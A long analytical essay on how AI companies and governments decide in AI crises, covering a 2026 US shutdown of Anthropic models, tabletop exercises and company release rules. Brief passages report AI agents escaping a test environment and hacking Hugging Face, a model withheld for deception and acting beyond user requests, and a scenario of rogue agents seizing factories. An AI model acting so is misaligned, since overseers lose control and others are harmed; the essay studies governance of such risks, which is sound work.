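By Sunday 14 June, Anthropic had sent senior technical staff to Washington, where they were due to meet the Commerce Department the next day. Two days after they arrived, the two sides were at an impasse. According to press reports, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. On 17 June, Trump and Amodei sat at the same table during a G7 summit, where allied governments called for cooperation on safety standards.

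Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. According to Reddie (2026), he allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again on Friday 26 June. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable the next day.

A US official told Axios that the delay arose because Anthropic wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate, and the company had to make more. Agency heads then gradually approved them, the official said. Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The company says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. If so, it is unclear why they asked for more.

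Tsebelis's theory accounts well for the contrast with the first day. One secretary with the president's backing could impose the controls. Once he had, the status quo was that the models were offline, and changing it required several agencies to agree. But those agencies may not have had real vetoes. Lutnick signed the withdrawal, CAISI belongs to his department, and Trump could presumably have overruled everyone. The two men probably chose to wait for the others, which was easy because the delay hurt Anthropic far more than it hurt the government. The company had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to go public.

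A company in that position will make concessions to end a delay. Bendor and Hammond's distinction between persuasion and bargaining is useful here, because a dispute only about whether the safeguards worked should have ended with a fix and a test. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, teams to work on shared priorities and a large amount of computing power for government research. In the letter withdrawing the controls, as quoted by Spencer Fane's lawyers, Lutnick listed three commitments by the company and reserved the right to bring the controls back if it broke them. Fortune (2026) reported that he had also written publicly about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which suggests he wanted more than a software repair. Anthropic describes part of its offer as a continuation of earlier work, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was in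 exchange for getting the models back.

Lutnick addressed that letter to Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, rather than to Amodei, the chief executive. Spencer Fane's lawyers took this as a sign that the two sides had negotiated without going through Amodei. A source told Axios that Amodei never stepped aside, but that Brown could go through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists.

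Missing procedures also added to the delay. The industry had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, and the House members could find no published test for restoring access. While the models stayed off, the company and the agencies had to work out what would count as safe enough. Under Model II, unfamiliar work like this should be slow. The 18 days are close to the 22 estimated from the delays of 1962, but the two cases are so different that the match may well be chance.

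Routines, vetoes and bargaining all predict a slow reversal, so how long it took can't show which mattered most. The order in which the models returned is more informative. Mythos came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable. There would have been little reason for that if the main obstacle had been the weakness in Fable's safeguards. Officials seem to have cared at least as much about who was using the models, which fits the earlier dispute over the access list better than it fits Amazon's report.

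### Permission for the next model

On the day Lutnick let some organizations return to Mythos, OpenAI confirmed it would release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted users. According to the analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI had played no part in Anthropic's talks, and in early July it was still discussing its own release with officials every day.

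On 13 June an official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because none matched Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. GPT-5.6 may have been the first to reach that level, or officials may have lowered the threshold. Outsiders can't tell which, because the administration has not published its criteria.

It says it finalized the voluntary framework on 1 August. A month later the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four government offices for information about it. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get access, with no oversight from Congress. The framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for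 the legal site Lawfare, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and listed basic things outsiders did not know, such as which models it covers, who has access to the framework, and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

Others had reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) refers to an earlier prediction that the June order would work as compulsory approval, and cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only".

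The executive order's text contradicts them, but the events support them. The government forced one company to withdraw its product, and within two weeks another agreed to a restricted release when asked. Kessler linked the two himself when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, replying that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway. An ordinary licensing system would at least have published standards and a way to appeal, which companies lack here.

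The shutdown matters to a theory of delay because an improvised response became a routine so quickly. The federal government went from the shutdown to a finished framework in about seven weeks, much less time than Allison usually expected organizations to need. In the eight-week example, such a routine could help the president find out sooner what the company's system can do, but 30 days of testing would take more than half of the available time. The framework also concerns models that a company intends to release, so a company planning to use its system secretly against a rival might never submit it.

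### Why stopping was the easier decision

On 12 June, the government needed Anthropic only to switch something off, which the company could do in an evening even though its leaders objected. An operation against a rival would depend on more people's help, so more of them could have an informal veto. The cloud provider's role in June also differed from the one in the example. Amazon did not have to cut off any computing power to stop Fable, because its chief executive, Andy Jassy, could tell someone with the authority to act. It is unclear whether he expected that result. Still, a provider that opposed a secret operation might use the same method, because making a phone call is much easier than confronting a customer.

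Lutnick could also reverse the order, which made it reasonable to act on thin evidence. If the order was a mistake, Anthropic and its customers lost a product for less than three weeks, whereas waiting could have let hackers exploit a real weakness. Nobody can undo a decisive use of AI, such as an attack on a rival's project, once it has done its damage, and the rival may retaliate. A careful president would therefore want much more certainty before approving one. Lutnick's decision to restrict a product in one day gives little reason to expect that a president would decide to use one as a weapon that quickly.

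The slow part of the June episode, restoring the models, may be the better guide. Several agencies had to become confident that a powerful AI system would behave as its makers said it would, which the safety chief would also have to judge in the eight-week example. That took 18 days, about a third of the time available in that example, and the officials knew they could switch the models off again if they were wrong. Hostility between Anthropic and the White House may have slowed the restoration and sped up the original order, and a single case can't separate the effect of that hostility from the effect of the institutions.

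## What happened when officials rehearsed AI crises?

Several research teams have put an invented AI crisis to one group after another to see where each group gets stuck. Repeating the exercise lets them compare outcomes, which isn't possible with the June shutdown because nobody can rerun it with a friendlier company or a different president. Some of the scenarios are also closer to a decisive use of AI than the June order was, because the players must respond to a rival that may be about to make a breakthrough.

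### A meeting of the Principals Committee

RAND, an American policy research organization, runs the largest series of these exercises, called "Day After AGI". They typically simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security. Ten to sixteen people play the officials, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they debate options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up. In the second of two turns, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they debate again. Finally, they recommend a course of action to the president.

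A session takes two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. In October 2025 RAND's Rich Girven reported 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, a later web page, puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

### Who attacked Los Angeles?

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise that began in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack by an unknown attacker hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, and that these agents are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories.

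All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have reached and to cut critical infrastructure off from further attack. They disagreed about much of the rest because they disagreed about who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would keep China from moving in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, players might want a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped control, they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks, which the government could hardly ask for while mobilizing against China.

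Under Bendor and Hammond's distinction, this disagreement is mostly about beliefs, which evidence could settle. But the players had to recommend something before the evidence came. They said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and more preventive measures. Their uncertainty was therefore a reason to act quickly as well as a reason to wait for evidence.

The officials got round part of the problem with "no-regret" options, which made sense whoever was to blame. These included strengthening the defences of military and civilian systems, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots. Every camp could accept them, much as every veto player can accept a plan in the winset. A decisive AI act would probably not qualify, because it would be a terrible mistake if the theory behind it were wrong.

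Players also found that they couldn't carry out some of the measures they agreed on. They did not know which machines were most at risk, or whether anyone could switch off only those. They would need help from the companies, some of them abroad, that make and operate the machines. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents but had no established way of doing so. They improvised ideas ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. The delay came from having no prepared option to order, as Model II would predict.

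One dispute looked harder to settle with evidence. Two groups discussed what to ask of ordinary citizens, and neither reached a consensus. Some players thought the public might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

Only 17 of the 50 players in these four runs were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group was made up entirely of people who had worked in government. Four runs is also a small sample: if only half of all possible groups would behave in a certain way, all four groups would still do so one time in sixteen. Smith and colleagues record how many groups raised an issue, but not how many players took each side or how long they argued.

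### A company that claims to have AGI

Two Moonshots is the scenario most like the eight-week example. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of it. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims amounts to AGI.

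Players wanted the government to have a quick way of finding out whether to believe either claim. They often favoured helping American developers, such as through capital investment and looser energy regulations. Some also suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

The players disagreed much more about what AGI would mean for national security. Some expected the first country to reach it to gain a lasting advantage, and others did not. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. A technical evaluation of the company's system might bring players closer together on the size of the advantage. It would do little to settle how much risk to humanity is worth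 accepting for a lead, so some disagreement would probably remain after any amount of testing.

The players in the RAND games also could not agree on how much time they had, because they defined AGI differently. Those who expected a first-mover advantage argued for a more aggressive response, which would have required "short-circuiting" the government's usual processes. This is the closest the games came to capture, because the people keenest to act also believed that the normal process was too slow. If such people succeed in shortening the process, they will probably get the policy they want as well, since a shorter process can leave out colleagues who doubt that the advantage exists.

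Arguing for a shortcut is easy in a game, though, because nobody had to go behind a real colleague's back or explain it to Congress afterwards. The result is better evidence about which officials would be tempted to take a shortcut than about how many would take one. In the eight-week example, it suggests that officials would also dispute the eight-week estimate. The engineers' figure is an argument for consulting fewer people, so anyone who wants a longer process has a reason to question it.

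### What they could agree to build

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, who included senior officials and specialists. In the scenario, a virus generated with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted closer monitoring of who was acquiring the weapons.

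Players' other recommendations depended on contested judgments about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only made a familiar one worse, and whether the government should restrict AI models or pursue the particular groups trying to misuse them. They also depended on what would justify escalation and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Early warning may have been easy to support because it didn't require players to settle these questions. A government with excellent surveillance would hear about the outbreak sooner, but would still have to decide whether to restrict the models.

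Players in RAND's 26 games about economic disruption also worried most about a shortage of tools, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026). In nearly every game, they warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets.

The most direct evidence of lost time comes from three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had funded FlowGPT's developer and promoted it as a national champion.

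The officials had no agreed threshold at which such attacks became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They could not evaluate FlowGPT independently and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had failed to govern a company it had backed. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost the leverage it had over the first model. International negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis.

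These players were all senior officials, and they lost time even though the organizers had already defined the crisis for them. The White House moved much faster in June 2026, but it had not staked its reputation on Anthropic. A government that has invested in an AI company, or depends on it for defence, may take longer to accept bad news about it. In the eight-week example, such ties would give the president a reason to put off asking whether the company's system is safe to use.

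### What a two-hour meeting leaves out

The format of the RAND games hides much of the delay that a real crisis would involve. In Robot Insurgency, a week passes between the two turns. Real agencies would have spent that week arguing about who was responsible, but players get the answer in the next briefing. Their options are also ready at the start, whereas the limited air strike was not ready in 1962. The facilitator's job is to draw a response from the group, so a group that would have broken up without agreement still discusses what to recommend. The committee only advises the president, so the game ends before anyone orders or refuses anything.

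Two hours is also too short to see people's opinions change, though it is long enough to record their first ones. With 13 players, each person has about nine minutes to speak, minus the time taken by briefings. Notes on the ExComm's first two hours would not have included its shift from an air strike to the blockade.

An afternoon's game also puts nobody's department or reputation at risk, so it probably understates how hard real officials would bargain. Most of the people who could block a plan are missing. Of the seven players in the eight-week example, only the defence secretary and the intelligence chief would normally attend a meeting of this kind. In Two Moonshots, the company appears only as a request in a briefing, so it can't withdraw its cooperation if it dislikes the answer.

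China also does only what the scenario's designers wrote for it. In July 2026, the think tank CSIS instead gave players a live opponent. In its *Red Kraken* exercise, members of Congress from two House committees played Washington against an AI agent that played Beijing. The agent drew on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

RAND's conclusions about missing capabilities should be discounted somewhat because the researchers set out to ask players which capabilities and plans they wished they had, and people in a simulated emergency can nearly always name some. A request for better information may reflect a real gap, but it can also be a comfortable way to avoid a hard choice. The European finding about thresholds is more persuasive because the officials used up the time with their own debate.

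Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects to this style of planning, which AI companies have also adopted for internal rehearsals. He argues that American cybersecurity policy has followed the same script for thirty years, treating catastrophe as inevitable and assuming that the public will panic, and that journalists then take the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. Girven describes the aim of RAND's games as preparedness, not prediction, which partly answers the objection. Repeated runs can't establish how likely a robot insurgency is, since the designers put one in every time, but they can still be informative about how people argue once the crisis has begun. However, Lawson's point about panic may apply to the two Robot Insurgency groups that worried about how the public would react, because neither had a real public to observe.

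Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency again with players who can trace the attack quickly. If those groups still divide over how to treat China, the original disagreement was not only about who carried out the attack. Organizers could also let groups adjourn without a recommendation and count how often that happens. This would be the first direct measure of stalling.

### An AI adviser joins the meeting

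Officials deciding whether to use AI decisively would probably have AI systems to advise them. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in June, describes a workshop in which technology and regional experts considered an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Chivvis and Kavanagh, who ran the workshop, offered the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military options and explain their likely consequences.

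The experts wanted to know at once how the assistant worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people around the table. Although such an assistant might be expected to save time, it gave them another source of advice to evaluate before they could rely on it. AI used by others could slow them down further. The workshop considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, which might lead the American public to demand a tougher response even after officials had shown it to be false.

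The experts also struggled to interpret China's actions once they learned that it might have handed some decisions to an AI, since a hostile move could be deliberate or a malfunction. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. If foreign leaders react the same way, an AI operation that went beyond its target could bring harsher retaliation than a similar human mistake, and officials who know this have another reason to hesitate.

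The workshop concluded that an AI assistant could either reduce groupthink or worsen it. The assistant could add options or play devil's advocate against the plan that everyone likes. But one expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and an analyst might hesitate to contradict an adviser with that reputation, especially when time is short. Officials could write down their own views before asking for the AI's, as they could when a leader tends to speak first.

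Chivvis and Kavanagh also expected an AI system's advice to favour the agency that built and owned it, because the developers' assumptions would shape its recommendations. They thought the best-funded agencies, such as the Defense Department, would probably have the best systems. In the eight-week example, the company's engineers already write the plan. If officials also ask the company's AI to assess it, the chief executive gains influence over both the plan and the assessment.

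These findings come from a discussion of a hypothetical AI assistant, with no comparison group that worked without one. The experts may have questioned the assistant so closely because it was new to them. Chivvis and Kavanagh thought that whether AI advice helped could depend on officials' training and experience with AI. People who use such systems every day might accept a recommendation much faster, which would reduce the delay but increase the risk of deferring to the machine.

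### Races played to the end

*Intelligence Rising* is a longer game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. Each turn, every team divides up its research effort and chooses up to two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted about four and a half hours each.

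In most games, the companies advanced faster than the governments could plan for, and governments mainly reacted to problems that had already appeared. The designers partly built this in by writing rules under which companies race ahead and cause trouble unless governments act early, and by giving each government two policy actions a turn, too few to attend to everything. The pace of the technology is therefore an assumption of the games rather than a finding. The players' choices are more interesting, because those who were free to regulate early generally didn't, and those who did sometimes turned to other goals a few turns later.

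In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from getting the most advanced AI. For example, China and the Chinese company Tencent might discover that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was close and launch a joint cyber operation to halt its work or steal the result. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this kind of sabotage between rival states. The players showed little of the institutional difficulty that Delaney thought might hold a government back. But a team of three doesn't have to persuade a general, a lawyer or a cloud provider, so each government behaves much like the single decision-maker in Allison's Model I. The rules also award victory to teams that meet their goals, and players don't have to live with the retaliation after the game ends.

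Negotiations that began late usually failed. Teams under time pressure seldom found terms that suited both governments, and when they signed a hurried agreement, one side often broke it, with cyber or military conflict in the last minutes of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw the best chances of success when players recognized the problem early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification. If the same is true outside the game, delaying a decision uses up the time for a peaceful settlement as well as the time for an attack. A president who is still undecided in the seventh week may only be able to use the system or do nothing.

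The evidence for these patterns is rather informal. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and drew up the findings. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory and a few client reports for the others. The players often knew a lot about AI, and in at least ten games more than half worked in AI development or governance. The groups that arranged games included think tanks, university courses, AI companies and insurers, but the published breakdown has no category for government bodies.

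The facilitators also noticed that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. RAND's players probably bring their own politics too, since they don't face the pressures of the offices they represent. Someone playing the defence secretary, for example, has no department expecting them to fight for it. These games are therefore a poor test of Allison's claim that officials' jobs shape the policies they support.

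## Where would a company, a government, or both together get stuck?

Unlike players in a simulation, who can recommend anything, real decision-makers would start from the approval rules already in force. The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish cover whether a model is safe enough to train, use inside the company or release, but they contain no procedure for using a model against a rival.

### Company rules on training and release

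Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models. Staff experts draft it and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or deployment. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

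The board and the Trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on a *marginal risk* argument, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' AI creates anyway. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Neither power lets the Trust block an ordinary decision.

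Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's top leadership can approve or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit whose board the committee belongs to, says the committee's authority covers safety and security practices across the company. Peters, a reporter for The Verge, wrote in 2024 that the committee could delay a model's launch. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, adds that directors may consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. If an operation against a rival counted as such a decision, directors could not support it on the grounds that it would make shareholders richer.

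OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy Californian and European law. It covers risks of severe harm, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Halting a rival's project for a year could easily do that much damage. But OpenAI uses the framework to judge whether a model is safe enough to deploy, and in the eight-week example the company would be causing the harm on purpose.

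Some of the rules might still catch such an operation indirectly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, so would probably see any agreement with the government or a cloud provider. OpenAI requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally. Anthropic has also promised to delay development and deployment if it has a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

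A company in the eight-week example could well be in that position. But whether one secret run counts as deployment is a matter of interpretation, which Anthropic leaves to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a director knew about the operation, they might argue that the board and the Trust had to approve it, because a chief executive who justified it by the danger of the rival's AI would be making something close to a marginal risk argument.

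In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic says companies with AI this powerful will probably need controls that stop even the chief executive from bypassing the internal rules on its use. This is the closest thing to a safeguard against capture, but Anthropic does not commit to following its industry recommendations regardless of what its competitors do.

### What binds a president

An American president needs fewer approvals. By law, the members of the National Security Council include the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state, defence, energy and the treasury. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff usually attend. The national security adviser normally chairs the Principals Committee, where most of the same officials meet without the president. The president can overrule all of them or decide without calling a meeting.

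Congress is entitled to hear about some operations but rarely has the right to stop them. If the government plans to hide its role in an operation abroad, the law on covert action requires the president to approve the operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. In exceptional cases, the president can limit the notice to eight senior members of Congress, who have no veto. The president's authority covers the government's own staff and systems, so using a company's system would still require the company's cooperation or a law compelling it.

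### Two models held back

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company did not intend to release the model to the public because it thought the model was too good at hacking. It gave the model to selected partners through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before other developers built something similar. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. In Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), an Anthropic manager said the company had become more confident in its safeguards.

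Neither account names the people who decided to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic had revised its policy five days before the announcement and has since listed no change to who approves a Risk Report, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer probably had the final say. It is also unknown how long the decision took. A data leak revealed the model's existence in March, so Anthropic had it for at least a week before the announcement, but it could have decided at any point.

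OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was too deceptive and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). Neither report makes clear whether Jain, the Safety Advisory Group or the company's leadership made the decision. Neither gives a date for the first bad test result, so again nobody outside the company can tell how long the decision took.

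The two cases are good evidence that a company will give up or postpone a valuable product when its own staff think it is unsafe. They are weak evidence about a decisive use of AI because the companies only had to stop something and could change their minds later, as with the June order. The public also heard about these decisions because the companies confirmed them, which a company planning a secret operation would not do.

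An earlier episode at OpenAI is easier to time. In early August, staff tested a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, and within days concluded that they could not rule out a "critical" ability to hack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines this as the ability either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI announced the finding on 7 August, the day after reaching it, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It launched the model on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

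Noticing the ability therefore took days, and making the model ready for release took four weeks, half the time available in the eight-week example. OpenAI noticed quickly partly because it already had a framework for spotting such abilities, first published in December 2023. Its staff were also on alert. Other OpenAI agents had recently broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company had stopped much of its model development for two weeks, as the journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported. A company that hadn't recently had such an incident might have been slower.

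In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI denied it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whatever happened to the team, the company could still recognize a dangerous ability a few weeks later.

### Four stages, three deciders

A decision of this kind has four stages. *Recognition* ends when the people who can decide know about the capability and believe in it. *Option design* ends when they have a plan they could order. *Authorization* ends when they approve or reject the plan, and *execution* is what follows approval.

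The eight-week example has three versions, each with different people in charge. In the first, the company acts without telling the government. In the second, a government agency can run its own copy of the system on its own machines, so the company and the cloud provider are not involved. In the third, the company and the government act together, and all seven players are involved. The table gives the most likely failure at each stage.

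| Who acts | Stage | Likeliest failure | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Recognition | Stall: staff treat the system as a hazard and lock it down | Executives discuss using it within a week of the tests |
| Company | Option design | Groupthink: a small team adopts the chief executive's plan | The first written plan already covers partial failure and retaliation |
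| Company | Authorization | Capture: the board hears afterwards | The board votes before the system runs |
| Company | Execution | Stall: the cloud provider or key engineers refuse to help | They know the purpose and help anyway |
| Government | Recognition | Stall: analysts want more tests before they tell the president | The president hears within a week of the first results |
| Government | Option design | Stall: the agency adapts an old plan and has to redo it | The first plan matches what the president asked for |
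| Government | Authorization | Capture: the president decides with a few advisers | The full council debates the plan, and leaders of Congress hear before the order |
| Government | Execution | Split: units do something different from the order | Records show the approved targets, size and timing |
| Both | Recognition | Stall: each side doubts the other's evidence | Both accept one estimate within two weeks |
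| Both | Option design | Split: the players settle on a half-measure | A complete plan, including any second run, reaches the president |
| Both | Authorization | Stall, then capture in the last two weeks | Everyone with a formal say answers by the end of week six |
| Both | Execution | Split: an agency or the company acts at cross purposes | Nobody acts outside the agreed plan |

These are forecasts of what is most likely, so one contrary case would weaken a prediction without refuting it. Most of the evidence would also stay secret for years. Organizers of exercises could test some of the predictions sooner, for example by counting how many groups write down a plan for partial failure before anyone asks for one.

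#### The company alone

OpenAI's August tests check for something very close to the ability in the example, so a company with similar tests should notice it quickly. The difficulty would come next, because the staff's routine for a dangerous ability is to isolate the model, restrict access to it and pause work on it. Each step makes the system harder to use, and the people taking these steps would have no reason to think about the rival. If the chief executive did see an opportunity, a few trusted colleagues would draw up the plan in secret. The case for written dissent and a second-chance meeting is strongest in that situation.

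Under approval rules like Anthropic's, a board could miss the decision without anyone meaning to deceive it. Executives who are used to deciding about models first and reporting afterwards may handle an attack on a rival the same way. The board could object, probably rightly, that it had never delegated this kind of decision, but by then the system might have run. The operation could also be illegal, depending on the method, and a company lawyer who heard of it in time might stop it.

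Keeping the secret for eight weeks would be difficult at a company with rules like Anthropic's. If the company judges that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, through misalignment or by automating research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It can leave out sensitive details, but the rival might still learn halfway through the eight weeks that something had changed. At least 200 employees also receive each full Risk Report. At the made-up leak rate of 0.1 per cent per person per week, 200 people would have only a 20 per cent chance of keeping a secret for eight weeks. They would know about the capability but not necessarily the plan, though knowing about the capability may be enough for a rival to try to protect itself.

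#### The government alone

A government with its own copy of the system would need only the president's consent to use it, which removes most of the vetoes. The delays would come from lower levels of government. Analysts would have to persuade their superiors that the capability was real, as those handling agents' reports from Cuba had to in 1962, and military planners would start from plans they already had. The agency that built the system would probably also assess it, so a president might hear little about its faults.

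An attentive president could then decide in an evening. The covert-action rules would give a few members of Congress a chance to object, but there might still be no diplomat in the discussion. A less attentive president would be more likely to end up with a compromise among departments. Capture seems more likely because few presidents would leave a decision like this to others.

Once the order goes out, the main risk is that officers fill its gaps with what they have practised, such as strikes on extra targets. An AI system that carried out the operation directly would leave less room for this, if it followed the written order exactly as intended. The operators would still have to translate a president's wishes into instructions for the system, and a mistake in those instructions could spread faster than anyone could correct it.

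#### Both together

A company and a government acting together would have the most to check. The company knows what its system can do, the agencies know how far the rival has got, and each has an interest in the other believing its estimate. The two sides have been in closer contact since the June 2026 order against Anthropic. In July, the government was reportedly approving which organizations could use the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the White House called participation voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Officials who already handle such models should be able to assess a claim about a new one in less than the two or three weeks an unprepared agency might take. They would also have more ways to put pressure on a company that hesitated.

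Closer contact helps less with authorization because it does not change what the players want. If the approvers decide one after another, a few refusals could still use up most of the eight weeks, and the president and the chief executive would then have an excuse to settle the decision between themselves.

Even an agreed plan could fail. The treasury can impose sanctions quickly, so it might sanction the rival's suppliers in the same week and alert the rival. The company might shrink the run to protect itself from lawsuits. Each side could reasonably think it was supporting the plan.

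The joint version is the most likely of the three to miss the opportunity, but it is the only one in which people from separate organizations, with different things to lose, examine the plan before anyone carries it out. The company acting alone would probably notice the capability first and face the fewest informed critics.

### When the theories disagree

Four conditions help determine whether to expect a late decision, as theories of routine and vetoes predict, or an early decision by a few people.

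The best place to start is the number of partners whose help the operation needs, because each additional partner makes it more likely that one of them will use an informal veto and stall the plan. If a dozen willing people can do everything, a formal veto may have little effect.

Secrecy makes groupthink and capture more likely, but a leader can't easily keep a secret while working with many partners. A leader can get around this by dividing the work so that nobody outside the inner circle understands its purpose, as Kennedy's circle did with the officers who removed the Jupiter missiles. Capture is more likely when the work can be divided this way, while a stall is more likely when people need to know the purpose to do their part.

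The leader's engagement matters most for splits. An engaged president can prevent a split inside the government, but less easily when a company and the government decide together. The president may also cause groupthink by stating a preference too early.

A deadline is the hardest condition to interpret because two of the theories predict opposite effects. In veto theory, reluctant players will accept more as inaction gets worse, so an approaching deadline should bring agreement. In the account of capture, leaders stop asking reluctant players as time runs out. The outcome probably depends on whether those players can see that inaction is getting worse and care about it. Sharing the latest estimate of the rival's progress in week five could help persuade them, so a leader who restricts it to two or three people has probably stopped trying. Deadlines have the least effect on routines, since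 an agency cannot do unrehearsed work quickly just because the president needs it.

### Delegation, deadlines and outside review

A board and a president could agree in advance who may authorize an operation and under what conditions. This would reduce the risk of a stall, because nobody would have to negotiate the procedure during the eight weeks. It would also make capture easier and give it legal cover. The person given this authority would usually also judge whether the conditions applied, much as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the company's policy.

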